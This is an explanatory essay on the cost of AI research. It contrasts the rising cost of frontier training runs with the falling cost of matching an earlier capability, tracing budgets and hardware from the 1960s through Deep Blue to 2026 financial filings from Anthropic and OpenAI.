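# The cost of frontier AI research and the falling cost of a fixed AI capability, from the 1960s to 2026

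## What is being priced: the newest system and a fixed capability

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT and Claude rest on large models. Developers train these models by using specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's numerical parameters until its outputs are good. For over a decade, the most capable systems have cost more to build each year, while building a system that matches an earlier one has become far cheaper. Both trends can hold because the most capable system keeps changing, whereas the capability of an earlier system is a fixed target.

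*Frontier cost* is the cost of producing the most capable AI system of its time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public datasets on AI development, estimates that training cost about $2 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, $40 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and $500 million for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, all in 2023 dollars.

*Fixed-capability cost* is what it costs, at a given date, to reach a level of performance that some earlier system already reached. Here the numbers run the other way. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the case of an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs: training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Their other case is GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of rented cloud computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed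 to match it for a tenth of the price. (The $4.6 million and Epoch's $2 million describe the same run. One is a rental price and the other a share of what the hardware cost to buy, so figures for a single run can differ by a factor of two before anyone has made a mistake.)

### From dollars to performance

Pilz and colleagues set out a small model of how money turns into performance. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing. The dollars buy a budget of *b* arithmetic operations, and the operations yield a trained model with performance *p*:

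b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

The budget *b* is the *training compute*, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The function f_h is *hardware price-performance*, the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. The function f_a is the efficiency of the training methods. *Algorithmic progress* is the improvement in this efficiency over time, as better methods and data let a developer reach the same performance with less training compute. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a model's error on text it has not seen before. What the model can do in the world is less precisely defined, and may improve suddenly while the measured error falls smoothly.

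Both functions improve from year to year. The investment needed for a given performance therefore falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect because more people can afford the result. The performance achievable with a given investment rises, which they call the performance effect. Frontier cost rises because developers have kept increasing their budgets, not because of either effect. A developer could freeze its budget and still have a better model every year. Training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to increased spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

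### What a research budget contains

The model above has a single input, dollars of training compute, but a real budget has several. The *final training run*, which produces the released model, needs chips, servers, a network to connect them, and electricity. Developers use a cluster of chips for more than one model, so the usual figure is an *amortized cost*, which is the hardware's purchase price multiplied by the fraction of its useful life that the run uses. If a cluster costs $800 million and lasts four years, a three-month run uses a sixteenth of its life and accounts for $50 million of the price, though the buyer still has to pay the full $800 million.

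Before the final training run, a developer runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data (training material that other models write), and trains models that it never releases. *Research compute* is all of this computing plus the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer.

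For models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* puts research staff at 29–49% of the development cost, hardware at 47–67% and energy at only 2–6%. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) divides the hardware share further, with server components at 15–22% of the development cost and the network between machines at 9–13%. Neither breakdown lists data separately, though a developer may buy, commission or generate it.

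### Two identities and a worked example

The cost of a run's computing is the number of operations in it divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. Growth rates divide in the same way:

growth in frontier cost = growth in training compute ÷ growth in price-performance

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline figures last updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Since 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4, the cost of a frontier training run should grow about 3.4x a year. Epoch's own figure is 3.5x.

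The figures agree more closely than such uncertain data justify. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 4x to 6x a year for the compute trend and 1.36x to 1.66x for the chips. Pairing opposite ends of these intervals gives cost growth of anywhere from 2.4x to 4.4x a year. Epoch's series of individual models from 2016 to Grok 4 grows at 2.4x, the bottom of that range, though outsiders have to estimate most of the costs in it from clues about chips and running times. Over three years, the cost of a $100 million run would grow to $1.4 billion at 2.4x a year and to $4.3 billion at 3.5x.

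The hardware rate is an average over a period of uneven growth. Epoch divides the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. The result grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales. Chip prices have risen, but performance has risen faster. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. The pace looks similar over a longer period. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s through 2025 and finds that performance in a common 16-bit number format doubles every 1.43 years, while release prices double roughly every 5.03 years. Performance per dollar therefore grows by a factor of about 1.41 each year. All these performance figures come from specification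 sheets. A run gets less than the peak out of its chips, and the identity holds only if that shortfall stays about the same from year to year.

For a fixed capability the two kinds of improvement multiply:

yearly fall in fixed-capability cost = algorithmic progress × gain in price-performance

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance threefold each year and hardware keeps improving at 1.49x a year, the cost of matching a system trained today for $100 million falls by a factor of 3 × 1.49 = 4.47 a year, while the cost of the newest frontier run rises by a factor of 3.4. The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses it and gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 and would need about 1,000 two years later.

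| Years from now | Newest frontier run | Matching today's $100 million run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $336 million | $22 million |
| 2 | $1.1 billion | $5.0 million |
| 3 | $3.8 billion | $1.1 million |

Better algorithms account for most of the fall in the right-hand column. On their own, they would bring the three-year figure down to $3.7 million, compared with $30 million for better hardware alone. The ratio between the columns does not depend on the hardware rate, because cheaper chips lower both by the same factor. As long as compute grows 5x and algorithms improve 3x each year, the ratio grows 15-fold annually.

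The threefold rate matters most here, and researchers dispute it. It measures *catch-up progress*, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an existing capability. The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests the rate could be twenty times as high. At that rate, the fall that takes three years in the table would take one.

The $1.1 million also covers only chip time. It excludes salaries, which do not fall by a factor of 4.47 a year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000, so four of them cost more for a year than the whole year-three run. The example leaves out failed experiments. At the ratio Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, a developer with a $100 million final run spends about $900 million on other research computing, and it is unclear how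 much of that a later developer would have to repeat. The example does not include the cost of training data, which a newcomer may have to pay for.

Training compute also leaves out the computing done when a model is used. This matters more with *reasoning models*, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer and get part of their performance from doing so. Training compute is therefore a weaker guide than it was to what a level of performance costs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, although much of the progress in top scores has come from models that cost more to run. Running costs thus show the same two trends as training costs.

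### Three readings of "more expensive"

People who complain that AI research keeps getting more expensive may mean total spending, spending per system, or spending per unit of progress. Evidence that one of these is rising is often weak evidence that the others are.

Total spending has risen steeply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. But a company's compute bill also grows when it gains customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 included $1.8 billion for running models for users and about $5 billion for research and development.

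Frontier cost, defined above as spending per system, has risen over the long run but not at every release. OpenAI used to increase training compute around a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* treats this exception as likely to be temporary. Infrastructure kept growing, so total spending can rise for a while even when the largest training runs do not.

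Spending per unit of progress is the hardest to measure. Its inverse is *research productivity*, the amount of progress per unit of research input, whether staff, compute or money. One measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores on a single scale. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the cost of a frontier run rises 3.5x a year over the same period, each new 14 points costs 3.5 times as much as the previous 14. Productivity measured this way would fall sharply, but the index has no natural unit, so 14 points gained now may represent more or less progress than 14 points gained two years ago. Counting researchers instead of dollars would also give a different result.

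### Discovering a method and copying it

In the worked example, the developer who matches the old system for $22 million already knows that it can be done and roughly how, which the original developer did not. According to Denain and Wu, a company at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and has to spend heavily to find out which ones work at scale, while a follower can learn from publications and rumours, study the leading model's behaviour, or take its existence as proof that the effort is worthwhile. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers likewise followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, some with several times less training compute.

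Followers can use a leading developer's models as well as its ideas. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the work that produced it. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it without paying to train it again. DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model R1 has been distilled into smaller models, and the smaller models lose more of its ability. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scores 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%.

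Companies that copy frontier systems still have to do research. If they could skip the experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their research compute than at the frontier. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not clearly fit it. Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies. Even at MiniMax, most of the spending on research compute went to something other than final training runs.

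The better algorithms that save money each year also cost money to find. AI companies and universities pay for the experiments from their research budgets, and the $22 million does not include this spending. The cost of a fixed capability can therefore fall very quickly while the world spends more and more on the research that lowers it.

Evidence on these costs comes from historical records, company accounts, reconstructions of single training runs, and old tasks that researchers have rerun with newer methods. Statistical estimates, controlled experiments and market prices provide evidence about how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper. Evidence about what research needs in order to advance comes from economic models and case reports of discoveries by small teams.

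## Historical records: budgets, machines and teams from the 1960s to about 2010

The cost of frontier AI research rose steeply in the period of *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers, which spread through the field from about 2010. AI research was over fifty years old by then, and its first budgets were tiny. The 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field ran on a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, about $90,000 at 2026 prices, while employers paid for the industrial researchers who attended. A year later John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started the Artificial Intelligence Project at MIT. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, their host laboratory gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return they supervised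 some of its six mathematics graduate students. The agreement was verbal, so there was probably never a written budget.

### Government money, from Project MAC to Strategic Computing

The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research. Its best-documented early grant went to Project MAC at MIT, which spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, or about $770,000 ($8 million in today's dollars). ARPA also raised its support for Stanford in 1965. The increase paid for better computers and five team projects in AI, but the National Research Council does not record its size.

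Even the MIT figure is uncertain. Project MAC worked mainly on time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, and AI researchers were among the users. A third of the budget may therefore understate what AI received, because the other two thirds probably paid for some of the computing those researchers used.

The speech programme of the 1970s is easier to price because it had its own budget. From 1971 DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years on five main groups competing to build systems that could recognise 1,000 spoken words. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the goal, but researchers disagreed about the tests and DARPA cancelled the planned second phase. Two Carnegie Mellon students from the programme, James and Janet Baker, went on to IBM, where their 1,000-word recogniser needed about an hour on a System/370 mainframe to decode one sentence. In 1997 their own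 company, Dragon Systems, was selling a 23,000-word dictation program for personal computers. The cost of this fixed capability had fallen sharply in about twenty years.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI for the British research council that funded it. He was sceptical of the whole field and especially harsh about robotics. Popular histories treat his report as a turning point. Brewminate, for instance, says the American and British governments ended their support for undirected AI research in 1974. But Technology's Stories dates ARPA's first cuts to around 1970, and in 1969 Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. Even so, the National Research Council finds that money for the three main university centres did not "even diminish much" at this stage, though officials wanted more reports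 and more tangible results. After Lighthill's report, DARPA moved funds from robotics to specific military goals, which hurt laboratories such as the Stanford Research Institute that had focused heavily on robots. American funding seems to have been redirected rather than to have collapsed. Without annual totals for the 1970s, it is hard to say how much money AI lost in either country.

Funding was much larger in the 1980s. Japan's trade ministry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year effort to build parallel computers for logical reasoning. Its cost is usually estimated at a little over ¥50 billion, which was around $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate, or over $900 million in today's dollars. DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and committed $1 billion over ten years, but that money also paid for chips, networks and parallel computers.

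| Programme | Money of the day | Approximate 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | $7,500 | $90,000 |
| AI share of Project MAC, mid-1960s | $770,000 a year | $8 million a year |
| DARPA speech programme, 1971–76 | $3 million a year | $22 million a year |
| Strategic Computing, as planned in 1983 | $1 billion over ten years | $3 billion |
| All US federal AI research, 1984 | $106 million | $340 million |
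| All US federal AI research, 1988 | $274 million | $760 million |

The two federal totals include Strategic Computing. Without it they are $57 million and $159 million, so the programme's classification affects the level of spending but not its growth. The National Research Council calls such budget categories somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. The totals also exclude industry's own spending, but the order of magnitude is clear enough. The entire federal AI budget for 1988 would cover about a week of Anthropic's spending on computing at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

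Strategic Computing also drew investors into companies that made LISP machines, very expensive computers designed around the main AI programming language. Sun Microsystems and others soon offered cheaper general-purpose workstations, and the market for LISP machines disappeared. AI laboratories had been moving to cheaper computers for two decades.

### One MIPS for thirty years

Government totals measure what the field received, not what one project needed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, claimed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second.

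The mechanism is simple multiplication:

power of one machine = price of the machine × computing power per dollar

Moravec thinks laboratories repeatedly spent less on each new computer as computing got cheaper, so their computing power stayed the same. A computer that costs a tenth as much as the last one is just as powerful if a dollar now buys ten times the computing. The prices below come from his book chapter, *Power and Presence* (1998), and the example machines and the 1990 price come from the article.

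| Period | Price of a typical AI machine | Approximate 2026 dollars | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | $100 million | Supercomputers of the day |
| 1970s | $1 million | $6 million | PDP-10, just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | $340,000 | VAX, 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | $30,000 | Sun-3 workstation, about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | $1,000 | $2,500 | Low-end personal computer, 1 MIPS |

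Prices fall 10,000-fold from the top row to the bottom, or about 40,000-fold after inflation. Over 25 years, that is a halving every 1.6 to 1.9 years. In Moravec's separate series of 150 computers, power doubled every two years up to the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s, so his figures are at least consistent with each other. The top row is the weakest, because his article says AI laboratories in the 1960s were already using medium-sized machines that cost "a few million dollars", not supercomputers. Starting from that price, the fall is still a few thousandfold.

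Moravec gives a shortage of money as the main reason laboratories did not keep spending the same amount and benefit from faster machines. Military support shrank as the Vietnam War ended, and when funding recovered in the early 1980s, more groups were sharing it. Stanford got its best computer of the late 1970s, a 1.5 MIPS KL-10, as a gift from the manufacturer, so its price would not appear in any AI budget. Nuclear weapons laboratories, by contrast, bought one new supercomputer after another, as he points out in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. Beliefs about what AI needed also mattered. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that McCarthy, his adviser, considered existing computers sufficient for human-level AI and thought the missing ingredient was theory.

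A comment on The Shape of Code's *relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) gives some independent support for the plateau. The commenter, a former member of the group behind MACSYMA, an algebra program, wrote that computers became cheaper rather than faster in the decade after 1975, and considers 1 MIPS a gross overestimate for the VAX. The commenter also remembers having a whole KL-10 to use on nights and weekends. Researchers normally shared a PDP-10 or KL-10, however, so each got only part of its power, and a private workstation with the same rating was a real improvement despite the plateau.

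MIPS is also an inexact unit. One common version defines 1 MIPS as the score of a VAX-11/780 on a test program, according to Wikipedia's *Millions of instructions per second*. Machines rated at "about 1 MIPS" in 1965 and 1985 could easily differ in speed by a factor of two or three, but this hardly matters when the price changed several thousandfold.

A more serious worry is which machines Moravec counted. The economist Robin Hanson asked him whether he meant the typical researcher's computer or the best one available to any AI researcher (Hanson 1998, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which also prints the replies). Much faster computers existed, such as the CDC 6600, which reached about 10 MIPS in 1965. Hanson believed that some AI groups had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990. Moravec agreed that a handful of laboratories had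 received one. In 1992 he had tried to run his own robot software on a model with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS because the processors spent too long exchanging data. His ordinary desktop workstation delivered 20 MIPS, so he concluded that two workstations would have been cheaper and far more convenient.

So the claim holds for typical projects but not for every project. Hanson also objected that many AI researchers had deliberately picked problems where they thought knowledge, not computing, was the bottleneck. If they were right, cheap machines did not hold them back. Moravec replied that they were wrong about their own field, and the success of learning systems since then supports his view. Either way, typical AI projects used cheaper and cheaper hardware for three decades, so rising cost is not a permanent feature of AI research.

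Their exchange also covered the trade-off between people and machines. Moravec imagined 1,000 researchers in 1998, each costing $100,000 a year, plus the same again for a workstation and its support. If human-level AI needs a million times the power of one workstation, and power per dollar doubles every year, the group would have enough power in year 20. Ten researchers with machines a hundred times as powerful would have enough in year 14, but Moravec doubted that so few people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. Hanson replied that the model was inconclusive without a formula for how discoveries depend on staff and computing together. He also said that if large teams were as efficient as small ones, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap. In the 1970s and 1980s, the AI field had in effect chosen more researchers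 over bigger machines, mostly unintentionally.

### Deep Blue: paying for special hardware

Computer chess researchers had access to computing power that no AI budget of the time could have covered. Companies including IBM, Control Data, AT&T and Cray sponsored computer chess for the publicity, and some programs ran on new supercomputers that were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories.

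IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games in May 1997, was the most ambitious of these efforts. It descended from ChipTest, a machine that Feng-hsiung Hsu, Thomas Anantharaman and Murray Campbell built at Carnegie Mellon in 1985. Lecture slides titled *Deep Blue* list a successor, Deep Thought, in 1989 and the first Deep Blue in 1996. The team was small, and a photograph in Mental Floss' *A Brief History of Deep Blue, IBM's Chess Computer* shows six people in 1997, including a manager and the chess grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

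IBM's contribution was hardware. *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chips that only searched chess positions. Each of the 480 chips could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, for a theoretical total of about a billion. Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* gives the machine's actual speed as 200 million positions a second, so on these figures the chips ran at around a fifth of their capacity.

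Moravec worked out what this would have taken without special chips. A chess program on an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, and 200 million positions a second at that rate comes to roughly 3 million MIPS. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors supplied only about 1,000 MIPS. For chess and nothing else, the custom chips multiplied the power of the machine some 3,000 times. (Moravec counts 256 chips rather than 480. Hsu designed them and is the better witness, and the estimate does not use the number of chips anyway.)

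Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for what the whole project cost, but some rough limits are possible. Six people for the full twelve years from 1985, at Moravec's $100,000 a year each, come to $7.2 million, or about $15 million today. That is probably too high for salaries, since the project began with three students, although IBM's overheads could raise it. The supercomputer ranked only 259th in the world in June 1997. Moravec puts the cost of the very largest machines of 1998 at tens of millions of dollars, so this one should have cost a good deal less. The main unknown is the cost of designing and manufacturing the chips. One of Moravec's commentators, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, guessed in 1998 that $20 reprogrammable chips could do the same job and that a copy of Deep Blue's chess hardware would need less than $6,000 of parts. He had not built one, and he too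 assumed 256 chips, but if he was right, nearly all of the expense was in the development rather than the machine.

Deep Blue's win depended on design as well as money. In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu credit the search chip and the parallel system, but also better rules for deciding which lines to search more deeply, an elaborate method for scoring positions and a database of grandmaster games. A larger budget could also have bought more hardware. IBM had sold at least one machine of the same type with over 4,000 processors, and Hsu thought a chess computer more than a hundred times faster was possible for anyone willing to pay. Ordinary computers later played better chess at a tiny fraction of the price.

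### Training compute before 2010

Deep Blue used its computing power during games. For systems that learn, published papers often contain enough detail to estimate the operations used in training, and these estimates give a longer and more uniform record than budgets do. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects such estimates for 123 milestone systems, chosen mainly for citations, historical importance or record performance. In its fit for 1952 to 2010, which is based on only 19 systems, training compute rises from about 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP and doubles every 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. For the ten systems that set a new record for training compute, the doubling time is similar, at 19.9 months. An earlier OpenAI analysis of older papers found a doubling time of about two years.

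Training compute that doubles every 21.3 months grows 1.48x a year. Hardware improved about as fast, by 1.41x a year from the 1950s to the 1970s and 1.59x a year in the 1980s, based on the doubling times in Moravec's series. The hardware cost of a milestone training run should therefore have stayed roughly flat from 1952 to 1990. But a small error in an annual rate compounds over 38 years, and Sevilla and colleagues' interval is consistent with anything from a seventyfold rise in cost to a thirtyfold fall. It does rule out cost growth near the recent rate of 2.4x to 3.5x a year. By 1997, hardware was doubling every year by Moravec's estimate, much faster than training compute, so runs may even have become cheaper for a while.

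Training compute grew about a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, although by Moravec's account AI machines stayed at 1 MIPS. Longer runs could explain most of this growth. The fitted trend passes through about 7 × 10^5 operations in 1960, which would take a 1 MIPS machine less than a second, and about 8 × 10^10 in 1990, which would take about a day. (A floating-point operation often took several instructions, so the real times were longer.) The early learning programs on this trend used almost none of their computers' capacity, so for decades researchers could train larger systems by letting them run longer.

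It also means that the runs cost very little. If a computer's price is spread evenly over a five-year life, one second on a $10 million machine costs about six cents, and a day on a $10,000 workstation costs about $5. Even if the true figures were a hundred times higher, they would have been far less than salaries. Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run, so failed attempts and experiments would add to the cost, but it would take a very large number of them to bring the total close to salaries.

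Much of AI research in these decades involved no training. Starting in 1965, a team of chemists, geneticists and computer scientists spent almost ten years developing DENDRAL, a Stanford program that used rules to work out the structure of organic molecules. Nearly all of its cost was the time of skilled people. A history of training compute omits such projects, and a history of machine prices includes only the smaller part of their cost.

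Training compute began growing much faster around 2010. It had been growing 1.48x a year, or about 50-fold a decade, but Epoch AI measures growth of 4.4x a year since 2010, a rate that would multiply compute 2.7 million-fold in a decade. Hardware speed did not keep pace, and runs that already lasted days could not be made a thousand times longer, so developers had to buy many more chips.

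## Company accounts: what AI developers spend now

Until 2026, outsiders learned what developers paid for those chips mostly from leaks and estimates. Then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it has to file a registration statement with several years of accounts at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. Auditors have to examine the annual accounts in such a document, but usually not the half-year and quarterly figures. Anthropic marks the prospectus as incomplete and subject to change.

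### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, $7.33 billion in 2025 and $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending grew 4.1x a year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual growth at 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. The cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4x to 3.5x a year, so Anthropic's rate is above that range and OpenAI's is within it, though the companies' spending also includes the cost of serving customers.

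In the table below, operating costs are revenue plus the operating loss. The half-year compute figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the third-quarter figures from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) has the other revenues and losses.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | All operating costs | Compute share of costs |
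|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.16 billion | $3.30 billion | 71% |
| All of 2025 | $7.33 billion | $4.59 billion | $12.65 billion | 58% |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.29 billion | $16.98 billion | 53% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion | $16.96 billion | $17.52 billion | 56% |

Compute accounts for more than half of Anthropic's spending. Its share fell between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 because other costs grew faster, from about $1 billion to $8 billion. Those costs grew partly because sales and marketing spending, which includes the cut that cloud platforms take for reselling Claude, rose 16-fold.

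Part of the third-quarter jump in spending came from higher prices. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic obtained $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than multi-year contracts. That is about half of the quarter's bill. Suppose, for illustration, that short-term capacity costs twice as much per unit and that Anthropic used none a year earlier. On long contracts, the same computing would have cost about $7.4 billion, and the bill would have grown 3.6x in a year instead of 4.8x. Growth in spending is then a poor guide to growth in training compute, at least over a few quarters.

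Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the cost when the supplier makes the capacity available. A quarter's expense therefore partly reflects what managers expected a year or more earlier.

Signed contracts give some indication of future spending. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About half is due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's compute expense in the twelve months before that date was about $21.8 billion, so the contracts already imply roughly a threefold increase. Not all the commitments are firm, because Anthropic can leave its SpaceX deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*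 reports those terms, and says the $110 billion Amazon contract runs until 2036.

### Research and customers share the same chips

Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost between research and customers. Tom's Hardware estimates the split by subtracting the cost of serving customers from the total computing cost, which was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The cost of revenue, which is mostly computing for paying customers, was $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 leaves $1.20 billion, just over half of that period's total.

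So research took a growing share of the computing while revenue rose 14-fold, though one might expect so many new customers to reduce that share. The shortage of chips may partly explain this. Anthropic reports that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, and with more chips it would presumably have served more of them.

The estimate also depends on how Anthropic allocates costs. A cluster might serve customers during the day and run experiments at night. If the company allocates the cluster's cost by hours of use, the night hours count as research spending. If it instead assigns the cost of all the capacity it needs for busy periods to serving customers, research spending includes almost nothing for those hours. Switching rules could move a large sum between the two categories even if every chip did the same work.

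The same figures give an upper limit for total research and development (R&D) expense, which also includes pay and data. Anthropic kept about 66% of its first-half revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, but still made an operating loss of $693 million, so its remaining costs were about $11.4 billion. R&D expense for the half-year was therefore between $5.9 billion and $11.4 billion, since the remaining costs also include administration.

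Google and Meta are harder to assess because their AI laboratories are part of much larger companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products. On the median estimates, OpenAI may have had slightly more computing power than DeepMind, but the ranges overlap too much to tell which had more.

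Accounts are even less informative about what the research achieves, because they include spending but no measure of capability. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third. This ratio depends on how many customers arrive, what they pay and how early the company bought its chips, so it doesn't measure research productivity. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If better research made those cuts possible, that progress lowered the ratio.

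### Why the net loss is misleading

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but its operating loss was $1.26 billion. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are debt that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can convert the loan into a fixed number of shares. If the shares triple in value, the investor's claim roughly triples too. The company then has to raise the liability on its books from $1 billion to $3 billion and report the $2 billion increase as a loss, even though no money has left the company and its researchers have used no more chips.

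Amazon and Google had financed Anthropic partly in this way, and changes in the value of such instruments produced $94.3 billion of the nine-month loss. CNN Chile attributes another $10.4 billion mainly to the accounting treatment of financing agreements with partners. The net loss has little to do with research costs. In the second quarter, Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, but reported a net loss of $66.3 billion.

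The distortion began before 2026. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) lists net losses of $8.3 billion for 2024 and $41.9 billion for 2025. The operating losses for those years were $2.98 billion and $8.06 billion. Even the operating loss is a poor measure of research cost, because it equals operating costs minus revenue. A developer that doubled its research budget could report a smaller loss if its sales tripled.

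By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. An analysis by the firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, treats the $9.4 billion difference as all the money the company has used up so far. Anthropic has spent much more than that on computing, but customers have paid for a good deal of the rest.

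### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI filed for a share sale confidentially, so its prospectus is not public. The technology writer Ed Zitron made its audited statement for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives the main figures as $13.07 billion of revenue, $34 billion of costs, an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. R&D accounted for about $19 billion of the costs, more than Anthropic's entire operating costs for the year.

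Research also accounts for a larger share of Anthropic's losses than of OpenAI's. Without any research, OpenAI would still have lost around $2 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned far more from its customers than it spent to reach and serve them, but research used up the surplus.

Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion, or almost $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 compute budget, which implies that the 2025 budget was also about $17 billion. The two figures probably match partly by chance, because OpenAI has other suppliers and its payments to Microsoft may cover more than computing.

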